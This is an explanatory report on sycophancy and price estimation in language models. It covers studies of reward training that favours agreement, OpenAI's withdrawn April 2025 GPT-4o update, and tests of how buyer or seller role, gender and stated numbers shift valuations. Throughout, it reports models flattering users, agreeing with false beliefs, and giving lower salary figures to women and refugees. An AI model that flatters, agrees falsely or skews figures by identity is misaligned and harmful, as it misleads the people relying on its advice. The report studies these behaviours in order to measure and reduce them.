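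Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement with a mistaken belief more than independent raters do, because they hold that belief themselves. Nobody has tested this on prices, but a seller who hopes for $12,000 and then rates the model's estimate is in this position.

Replacing the raters with a model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities. For "social harmony", it wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such instructions wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. The gap was small even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to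 cause it. Randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

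The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores the honest valuation of the car 0.3 points higher than the flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest valuation scores 0.14 points higher overall, and with β = 0.1 the flattery rate falls from 10% to about 3%. If the same two signals have equal weight, the flattering valuation scores 0.1 points higher overall, and the flattery rate rises from 10% to 23%.

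OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. The trial measured approval, so it was a poor way to detect a model whose answers were too geared towards winning approval.

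The account is first-hand, and OpenAI admits a mistake in it, but the company called it an early assessment. It doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

### Training against sycophancy

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery.

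Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from an answer's score whenever it agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the car example, that penalty is 0.41, equal to the flattering answer's advantage, and it would keep the flattery rate at 10%. They proved this result mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty. Using the penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing when the user is wrong. For a car, that means knowing the market value, which a developer could estimate from sales records but a rater may not know.

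Another approach is to change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. More simply, Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation the Claude 2 reward model scored, and its choices became less sycophantic. It still did much worse than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

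Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then made some forms of sycophancy worse, including biased feedback on arguments. A developer who corrected the raters' choices might therefore still have a model that agreed too readily.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

A coaching model could stop praising users and still approve a bad price. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether false agreement, correct agreement and praise come from the same process in a model. The tests used arithmetic and simple facts that the models knew. For instance, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model could agree or disagree, with or without a compliment.

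A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over answers that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. The difference is a "direction" for that behaviour, and adding it to the model's numbers makes the behaviour more common.

In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adding the direction for false agreement changed how often it occurred by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The larger of the side effects on correct agreement and praise averaged 1.0 point. The behaviors were harder to change separately in a smaller Llama model, where a 38.8-point change in praise came with an average side effect of 7.9 points. In the Qwen model, the directions for correct and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers but diverged later, while praise had its own direction throughout.

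These results suggest that a developer could reduce false agreement without making a model reluctant to agree with a user who is right. They also mean that tone is a poor guide to accuracy. A price adviser may open with "Great question!" and still give a sound estimate, or may sound dry and just repeat the user's number. However, the evidence on praise comes mostly from artificial examples, and the study didn't cover other forms of sycophancy, including one that matters for coaching. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants from 2023 judged arguments, poems and maths solutions more favourably when users said they had written or liked them.

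*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) traced how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. The researchers used questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the suggestion, then copied internal numbers from the run without the suggestion into the other run. If the right answer came back, the numbers they had replaced carried the suggestion's influence.

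In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the user's suggestion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A few attention heads, components that move information between words, carried the suggestion. Copying the output of four of them cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", largely different heads were involved, and several of them seemed to suppress the original answer. A fix for suggested answers may therefore not help when a user objects without suggesting one.

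The researchers also compared this model with its base version, which had only learned to predict text. Most of the same heads already carried the user's suggestion in the base version, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the finished model (0.116 against 0.051, where 1 means that a head accounts for the whole change of answer). The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Later training thus strengthened an existing tendency, but it included more than preference training, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from raters' choices.

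If prices work the same way, a user who says "I'm thinking this is a $9,000 car" influences the model's estimate before the model has retrieved a value of its own. This is a guess, because the study used three small models and questions with one correct answer.

### Do agreeable characters agree more?

Designers of practice opponents often give the model a character, whose personality could make the model more or less sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested this by having 13 small open models each play 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first answered a 40-item personality questionnaire about the character, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "Don't you agree?" A program scored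 each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. But in those nine models, the average character agreed less than the plain assistant with no character. The table shows three of the nine, followed by two exceptions.

| Model | Plain assistant's agreement score | Average character's agreement score | Correlation between agreeableness and agreement |
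|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

For practice opponents, this suggests that almost any character may be better than none, and that a blunt one is better than a kind one. This fits the earlier finding that competitive personas made simulated sellers win more often. However, the program identified agreement by keywords, so it may have missed cases where a gruff character agreed in unusual words. The statements were also opinions, and agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily wrong. A character who disputes someone's politics also won't necessarily hold out for a higher price. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the experiment, showed the opposite pattern, so designers should test a persona on the model they plan to use.

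### Pleasing a learner by refusing them

A learner who wants realistic practice should prefer a simulated seller who holds firm to one who gives in. But a learner who has just failed to get the car may click thumbs-down, and the reward model receives the same signal whether the click means "unrealistic" or "I lost". If 60% of learners rated the yielding seller higher, the arithmetic would be the same as for the flattering valuation.

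No study described here has measured how training on learners' ratings changes a practice opponent, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The uninstructed chatbots in the MIT experiments pleased their counterparts but got worse deals, as one would expect if training rewards satisfaction. But many users of ConvoDojo and some users of Trucey asked for tougher opponents. People may rate an easy opponent highly in the moment, yet ask for a tougher one when they think about what the exercise is for.

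A developer could therefore wait until learners have bargained with real people, then ask them a narrower question, such as "Did the seller behave like a real one?" Some of the reward could also come from a program that checks whether the opponent kept to its reservation price, since that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Training on automatically scored negotiations got the small Qwen model to stop selling below cost.

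### How sycophantic recent models are

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published one of the broadest recent comparisons of how often models agree inappropriately. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement, and used a language model to grade the replies. Its grades matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. The newest models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately. The leading models of December 2026 are newer and may score differently.

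The user's attitude also mattered. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. A user who words a price question in a way that invites disagreement may therefore be less likely to get inappropriate agreement.

Information about the user also made models more agreeable. When the researchers put a paragraph describing the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. Many assistants now keep such information between conversations, so a seller whose assistant has a detailed profile of them may get a more flattering valuation than a stranger would. However, the researchers used invented users and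 didn't ask about prices. Tests with financial and audit figures, covered later, are closer to price advice.

In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A price adviser with that fault might tell the car's seller that $10,000 is too much to hope for.

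## How accurately models estimate market prices

A model can misjudge the car's price without flattering or discouraging anyone. If most of the prices in its training data come from a year when used cars cost more, it may give every user an estimate of $11,000 for the $10,000 car. This 10% error isn't sycophancy, because the estimate doesn't depend on who is asking.

To detect flattery, a researcher needs the model's neutral estimate, the price it gives when the question reveals neither the asker's side nor a hoped-for number. Suppose the market price is $10,000 and the neutral estimate is $11,000. If the model tells a seller who hopes for $12,000 that the price is $11,000, it is wrong but has not flattered the seller. If it tells a buyer who hopes for $9,000 that the price is $10,000, it is right only because $1,000 of flattery cancelled out its error. Tests of accuracy therefore use neutral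 questions, which exclude any shift caused by the asker.

### Scoring an estimate

Suppose a model values three cars:

| Market value | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $11,000 | +10% |
| $20,000 | $18,000 | −10% |
| $5,000 | $6,500 | +30% |

The most common score is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which ignores the direction of each error. For a model whose three estimates are off by +10%, −10% and +30%, the MAPE is (10 + 10 + 30)/3, or 16.7%. The mean signed error keeps the plus and minus signs and is +10%, so this model tends to overestimate. The median absolute error is 10%, and a single very bad estimate affects it less than the MAPE. Some researchers instead count the estimates within 20% of the true price, which here is two out of three.

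The average signed error can be small even when individual estimates are far off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A few very large overestimates can dominate the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), because an estimate can be 500% too high but no more than 100% too low.

### Prices from memory

Given only a description of an item, a model produces a price that fits the adverts, price guides and discussions in its training data. It rarely recalls an exact price. *MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for the closing share prices of small American companies on particular dates. GPT-5.1 declined all 200 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered just over half, but got only 8.5% of the prices right to within 5%.

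A model can still make a reasonable estimate, because similar things tend to cost similar amounts. Trirat and colleagues also had models estimate rents and sale prices for 1,000 American homes from their basic features. They compared the models with LightGBM, a standard statistical program trained on other homes in the same records, and with simply assigning every home the median rent or price for its metropolitan area.

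| Method | Average error (MAPE), rent | Average error (MAPE), sale price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8% | 184.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.9% | 199.5% |
| LightGBM | 33.6% | 76.8% |
| Area median | 33.4% | 126.2% |

On rent, all five language models beat LightGBM. On sale prices, an average error of 184% must come largely from estimates far above the recorded prices, which could happen if the records are old. If a home last sold for $100,000 decades ago and is worth $400,000 today, a correct estimate counts as a 300% error. LightGBM would then have an advantage because it was trained on the same records.

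*GenZ* (2025) also found large errors in estimates of house prices. GPT-5, given no examples, had a median error of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, so half its estimates were wrong by a factor of about 1.46 or more. For a $500,000 house, an error of that factor would mean an estimate of about $342,000 or $731,000.

### Ten comparable houses

Valuers usually start from comparables, which are recent sales of similar properties nearby. Users can paste comparables into the prompt too. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps, using 1,000 homes each from King County (the area around Seattle), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The records dated from 2014 to 2023.

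The study used twelve prompts, all of which described the home. There were six versions with different comparables: none, three or ten nearby homes, three or ten homes with similar features, or a mixture of five nearby and five similar homes. Each version came with and without a short report on the housing market. Estimates were generally least accurate with no comparables, more accurate with ten than with three, and most accurate overall with the mixture. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the mixture without the market report.

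| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Average based on ten comparables | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| LightGBM without map coordinates | 23.9% | 31.4% | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| LightGBM | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |

Outside Beijing, the language models were roughly as accurate as a version of LightGBM without map coordinates, though LightGBM was trained on thousands of homes and the language models were given ten. The full version of LightGBM, which included coordinates, was more accurate everywhere. This suggests that the language models estimated the value of a home's features fairly well but made poor use of its location. With ten nearby homes and a market report in the prompt, the lowest error in King County fell to 13.9%, level with LightGBM's.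 But this was the best result from twelve prompts for that county, and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

In Beijing, prices were changing so quickly that the comparables were misleading, and even a plain average based on them was 38% off. Adding a monthly report on the city's market cut Llama's error from 40.2% to 33.2%. National quarterly reports made little difference to the estimates for Flanders or Barcelona.

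### Price ranges that are too narrow

A price adviser can express uncertainty by giving a range, such as $9,000 to $11,000 for the car. These ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true price as often as the adviser claims. Geerts and colleagues asked each model for ranges that would contain the price 90% of the time, then counted how often the ranges did.

| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
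|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| LightGBM with a calibration method | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's price ranges in King County were about $98,000 wide on average, and nearly two out of three missed the actual price. LightGBM's ranges averaged about $316,000 wide. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer language models may estimate their uncertainty better.

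Special training can produce better ranges. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Mistral model modified to output 200 points along a range of likely prices instead of words, and trained on 350,000 used-car adverts from Craigslist. Its ranges were better calibrated than those of the traditional methods tested, and the midpoint of its predictions had an average error of 6.3%, or $630 on a $10,000 car. The result is encouraging for used cars, but it comes from a specialised program, not a general chatbot. The test measured how well the model predicted asking prices, and the researchers had removed about 10,000 adverts with implausible prices.

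### Second-hand goods: comparables against model size

The value of a used phone or handbag depends heavily on its condition, and prices change quickly. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that suggests prices to sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. For each new item, a search program finds 50 similar products advertised in the previous 90 days. A language model then compares their descriptions with the seller's and suggests a price.

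The researchers tested the system on 72,561 products and counted the estimates within 20% of the seller's asking price. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 17.4% without comparables and 49.2% with the 50 comparables. Averaging the prices of those 50 products gave 22.7%, so a large part of the benefit came from the model's ability to judge which products were really similar. Further training raised its score to 54.6%.

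Most of the gain came from the first few comparables. The trained system scored 19.2% with none, 45.7% with one and 50.9% with five. Its score peaked with 50 comparables and was slightly lower with 100, a drop the researchers attribute partly to irrelevant products.

Model size mattered less. With the same 50 comparables and no special training, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Estimates within 20% of the asking price |
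|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% |

GPT-5.2 was only four points ahead of a small open model, and the trained version of that small model beat GPT-5.2. Newer models may widen the gap, but someone pricing a used phone probably gains more from finding the prices of five closely similar phones than from paying for a larger model.

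The system also adjusted for condition when the description mentioned it. It valued an iPhone 16 at $840 with 95% battery health, $780 with 70% and $653 with a dead battery, while the marketplace's previous method gave $870 for all three. But the language model receives only the text, so it can't allow for a scratch that appears in the photos and not in the description. Missing details such as the brand or condition caused about 20% of the failures the researchers examined. Poor comparables caused another 20%, because the search found nothing relevant or the prices it found varied too much. Poor comparables are a particular risk for unusual items and small local markets.

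The system can flag many of its doubtful estimates. While a model writes a price, it assigns probabilities to the possible next digits, and widely spread probabilities indicate uncertainty. When the system withheld the least certain 30% of its phone prices, 78% of the rest fell within the 20% margin. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't see these probabilities and has to rely on the kind of stated range that Geerts and colleagues found too narrow.

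### Asking prices and live search

Wang and colleagues attribute about 40% of the failures to sellers' differing preferences, since some price low to sell quickly while others hold out for more. Some of the estimates counted as wrong may therefore have been closer to market value than the seller's price. An estimate can also match the seller's price but miss the market value, which is harder to notice. If comparable cars are advertised at $10,800 but sell for $10,000 after haggling, a model that predicts the adverts perfectly would score zero error in such a test, yet overestimate the market value by 8%. The Barcelona data have this weakness too, because they record adverts and not completed sales.

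The new system looked even more accurate after its launch on Xianyu. In a ten-day trial, 72% of its suggestions were within 20% of the price the seller chose, compared with 40% for the previous method. However, sellers saw the suggestion before choosing a price, so the 72% partly measures the system's influence on them. The suggestion could act as an anchor, and 17% of sellers accepted it unchanged.

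An assistant with live web search can look up the prices of similar items, which should help when its training data is out of date. The Xianyu results are only a rough guide to how well such searches work, because the marketplace had excluded counterfeits and misleading adverts and kept only products that attracted many clicks. A general web search may return last year's prices, a dealer's price for a car with a warranty, or the price of a different version of the same product. It will also find asking prices more easily than sale prices, because adverts are public but private buyers seldom publish what they paid.

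### Pay

Salary estimates are easier to check because governments publish earnings data. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) compared salaries recommended by two older models with median US earnings in 18 occupations. GPT-3.5's figures had a correlation of 0.97 with the official ones, but an average error of 15.7%. A high correlation shows that a model ranks occupations well, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that doubled every salary would have a perfect correlation.

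*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 2,004 applications for H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers. Half the jobs had titles related to AI, and the researchers matched these with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models estimated each salary from the job title, occupation, location and industry. They had no web search, and their reasoning was off or minimised, so the test measured quick answers from memory.

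On average, the estimates were 3.5% above the official figure for ordinary jobs and 11.0% above it for AI jobs. For an official wage of $120,000, that means an average estimate of about $124,000 for an ordinary job and $133,000 for an AI job. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in these averages, so individual estimates could be much further off. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the official wages of the matched jobs differed by 2.7%.

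These figures may overstate the models' error. The official figure was the "prevailing wage", the minimum an employer must offer for that kind of job in that area, and many employers pay more. The prevailing wage also depends mainly on occupation, place and skill level, which the researchers had matched, so it would reflect little of any real premium for AI work. Trabelsi and colleagues show that a job title can change an estimate by a tenth, but records of actual pay would be a better test of whether the higher estimate is wrong.

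## How the asker's side, identity and stated number change the price

In the visa experiment, an AI-related job title raised the models' salary estimates by 10%. A salary estimate can reasonably depend on the title, because the title describes the job, but a car's market value should not depend on who asks about it. A researcher can test whether a model's estimate depends on the asker by describing the same car each time, changing one fact about the asker, and comparing the answer with the neutral estimate. The fact might be whether the asker is buying or selling, their gender, or the price they mention.

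### Measuring the pull of a stated number

When the asker mentions a price, a simple ratio measures how far the answer moves towards it:

w = (answer − neutral estimate)/(stated number − neutral estimate)

Suppose a model's neutral estimate for the car is $10,000. A seller says they are hoping for $13,000, and the model answers $11,200. The answer has moved $1,200 across a $3,000 gap, so w is 0.4. If the model ignores the hoped-for price, w is 0, and if it repeats that price, w is 1. A negative w means the answer moved away from the stated number, as it might with a model that is too discouraging.

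The ratio uses the neutral estimate rather than the true value, so it excludes ordinary error. If the neutral estimate were $11,000, the same answer of $11,200 would give a w of only 0.1.

The stated number has to be well away from the neutral estimate. A model often gives slightly different answers to the same question, and if a user hopes for $10,200, a chance difference of $200 can change w from 0 to 1. With a hoped-for price of $13,000, the same $200 changes w by only 0.07. Averaging many answers reduces the problem further. The number also has to be plausible, because a model might ignore a hoped-for price of $100,000 but still move its estimate toward one of $13,000.

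A w above 0 isn't always a mistake, since the number may be evidence. Suppose the model's estimate and somebody else's are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate way to combine them gives the other person's number this weight:

ideal w = m²/(m² + s²)

Here m is the typical error of the model's estimate and s is the typical error of the other person's. If the model is typically off by $1,000, it should give a weight of 0.5 to an equally accurate appraisal, but only 0.1 to a guess that is typically off by $3,000. A hope should usually get less weight than a guess, because wanting $13,000 for a car is not evidence that anyone will pay it. A w of 0.4 for a hoped-for price would therefore be a strong sign of sycophancy.

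### One job, two sides

The asker's side can affect the answer even when nobody mentions a number. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT what the opening offer should be in a salary negotiation. The job was always a Program Manager II position at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the candidate was a recent graduate with two years of internship experience. Half the prompts were written as if by the graduate and half as if by the hiring manager. The researchers also varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and sent 395,200 queries in all.

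| Model | Advice to employee minus advice to employer (median) | Same gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | $7,500 | $4,321 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | $20,000 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $25,000 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o | $23,000 | $22,357 |

The gap may reflect sound tactics, because both sides asked for an opening offer and, like the car's seller and buyer, have good reason to start far apart. Geiger and colleagues accept that the difference may be reasonable but are more troubled by how much it varies between models. The job and the candidates were the same, so it is hard to see why the two sides should open $7,500 apart with one version of ChatGPT and $25,000 apart with another. The experiment had no pay records to show which gap was closer to good advice.

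A test for sycophancy has to ask about value, as in "What base salary do people with this background earn in this job?", because the graduate and the manager should get the same answer. The test also needs a version of the question from someone on neither side. If the model tells that person $100,000, the graduate $112,000 and the manager $95,000, it has shifted its answer by $12,000 in the graduate's favour and $5,000 in the manager's. Geiger and colleagues had no neutral version, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-4o's $23,000 gap came from advising employees to ask for more and how much from advising employers to offer less.

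A question about value can be ambiguous. A seller who asks what a car is worth may mean what a dealer would pay for it, while a buyer may mean what a dealer would charge, so different answers could both be correct. A better question specifies which price is meant, such as the average price of comparable cars sold privately in the past three months.

A model can also infer something the asker didn't mean from which side they are on. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models for the lowest price they would accept for a ceramic mug they had just received, and the highest they would pay for the same mug. These are reservation prices, so they can differ without any sycophancy. But the paper suggests that a model may take selling to mean wanting to get rid of something, which would push the price down. If a model giving price advice makes the same association, "I'm selling my car" could lower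 its estimate while sycophancy raises it. The two effects could cancel out, in which case a test that compared only buyers with sellers would detect neither.

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024. The later salary studies described next tested only advice for candidates, so they can't show whether current models still advise the two sides so differently.

### Who is asking about pay

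A language model's salary advice may also depend on who the candidate is. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 6,000 open-ended questions about job negotiations from imaginary professionals who each said whether they were a man or a woman. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old and worked in one of three occupations, and the researchers kept their qualifications the same. The salaries suggested to men were on average $2,408 higher than those suggested to women.

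The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 80,000 queries to four models, in which only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four recommended higher target salaries for men. The average gap was $5,820, but it was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. The models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help a higher priority for men.

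*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of identities. Users asked what salary to request first when applying for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields such as law or medicine. Some gave their sex, their ethnicity, or whether they were an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. The researchers asked each question 30 times and compared users within each category, such as men with women. Of 400 comparisons across four models, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Women often got much lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. The models tested were older ones, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini.

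Geiger and colleagues included graduates who gave no pronouns as a neutral comparison. On average, GPT-4o advised graduates with masculine pronouns to ask for $1,452 more than this neutral group, and those with feminine pronouns to ask for $644 more. Without the neutral group, a reader might assume from the $809 gap between the two that the model had lowered its figure for women. The effect of the asker's side was about 28 times as large as that gap.

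These differences are bias, not sycophancy, because the users had expressed no hope or belief for the model to agree with. The model inferred something about them from their group. The result may be the opposite of flattery, as when a woman who wants as much money as possible gets a lower figure than a man would. Born and colleagues draw the same distinction, but add that the answers may reflect what men and women would each be expected to approve of. Their experiment can't show whether this is the cause.

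A further experiment could separate the two. A man and a woman with the same qualifications would each ask a model about the same job, first without mentioning a figure and then saying they hoped for $150,000. A gap between the model's first answers to them would be bias. How far each answer then moved towards $150,000 would give a separate w for each person.

A cautious adviser might also have a tactical reason to suggest lower figures to women, since Geiger and colleagues point out that women and minorities often face discrimination when they negotiate aggressively. But a woman who receives only a number can't tell that the adviser has lowered it for this reason, so she can't decide for herself whether to risk asking for more. Tactics couldn't justify giving women a lower answer to a question about what the job pays.

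### A $2.43 necklace in different company

Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, came closer to testing valuation. Lee photographed a necklace that had cost $2.43 online and asked models to estimate its price. One photograph showed the necklace alone, for a neutral estimate. The others showed the same woman wearing it in a tailored blazer against a wood-panelled wall, at a party, or in casual clothes in a recycling yard. Each model saw each photograph in about ten separate conversations.

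| Model | Average estimate, jewellery alone | Worn with a blazer | Worn in the recycling yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $18.90 | 3.30 times as high | 0.99 times |
| GPT-5.6 | $31.00 | 1.96 times | 1.47 times |
| Grok 4.5 | $33.10 | 1.87 times | 1.52 times |
| Kimi K3 | $45.50 | 2.28 times | 0.64 times |

All four models gave a higher price when the wearer was dressed formally, but otherwise they disagreed. GPT-5.6's highest average, $128.50, was for the party picture. Grok's price seemed to depend more on whether a person was in the picture than on what she wore. A written description of the setting was enough to produce the effect. Six models priced the necklace 2.2 to 3.9 times higher when the text described the blazer than when it described the yard, although the two texts also described the earrings differently.

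The experiment shows why the neutral estimate matters. Kimi's average for the formal photograph was $103.90, nearly 43 times what the necklace had cost. But its estimate for the jewellery alone was 18.7 times the cost, so the blazer and the wall account for a factor of only about 2.3. The remaining 18.7-fold gap is Kimi's ordinary error, or arguably no error, since shops may charge far more than $2.43 for a similar-looking necklace.

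Some of the shift could be reasonable inference, because people in expensive clothes probably do own more expensive jewellery on average. It's harder to justify tripling the price of a necklace visible in the picture. The wearer wasn't necessarily the person asking, but someone who sends a photo of themselves wearing a watch they want to sell reveals the same cues, as does someone who mentions their job and neighbourhood. The study used one necklace and one wearer, and the photographs differed in lighting and pose as well as clothes, so it can't show how large the effect is for other goods.

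### Numbers that come from the other side

The most common stated number in haggling is the seller's opening price. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with each other over 161 items from Craigslist. They ran 322 negotiations in each of three versions. In the first, neither side had special instructions about the opening price. In the second, they told the sellers to open above their target price. In the third, they also warned the buyers that the sellers would do this.

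The table shows how much the prices rose, as a share of the gap between the two sides' target prices. The seller was GPT-4o in the first two rows and Qwen2.5 in the others. Both o1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Buyer | Price rise without a warning | Price rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
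| QwQ | 18% | 0% |

QwQ, which was built from Qwen2.5, resisted the high openings significantly better than Qwen2.5 did, with or without a warning. o1 resisted them better than GPT-4o only after a warning. In one apartment negotiation, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. GPT-4o and o1 each played the buyer after being warned about high openings, and the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o agreed to $2,400 and o1 to $1,950.

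Some of this is rational, because an unwarned buyer can reasonably take a high opening as a sign that the seller has a high limit. A warned buyer has much less reason to do so, which makes the results with a warning better evidence of anchoring. Even those aren't conclusive, because sellers told to open high may also have bargained harder afterwards. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise reports that when models bargained with each other, higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices.

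People who judge a negotiation by how it felt may misjudge the price. Takenami and colleagues read 50 pairs of negotiations in which GPT-4o played both sides. In 32 pairs, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller opened high, although high openings led to higher prices. It apparently counted the seller's concessions from an inflated price as a success.

### Numbers that come from nowhere

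Anchoring is clearest when the number is plainly irrelevant to the answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. The guesses differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so w is 20/55, or about 0.36. This version of the ratio needs no neutral estimate because it compares answers after a high and a low number.

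*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) put similar questions to six small, old models. The typical shift was about 7 points (w = 0.13), though it varied widely between models and questions. The comparison with humans is loose because the human figure comes from a single question. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), stating the total of two dice before a fixed shoplifting case changed the sentence that a model called Jev implied.

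Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examined the internal workings of four small Qwen and Llama models to see how an irrelevant number affects an answer. Each model answered 100 questions after reading a sentence about a slot machine that displayed a number. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the slot machine showed 15 or 49. The researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave when Xs replaced the number. High numbers raised the finished Qwen model's answers by an average of 20% of the range of options, which would be about seven days in this example, but raised the finished Llama model's answers by only 2%.

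To trace the effect, the researchers did the following:

1. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the anchor, with and without the slot machine's number.
2. They ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each seemed to contribute to the difference.
3. They kept the highest-ranked connections as they were without the number, and replaced everything else with values from the run with the number.
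4. They checked how much of the preference for the correct answer survived.

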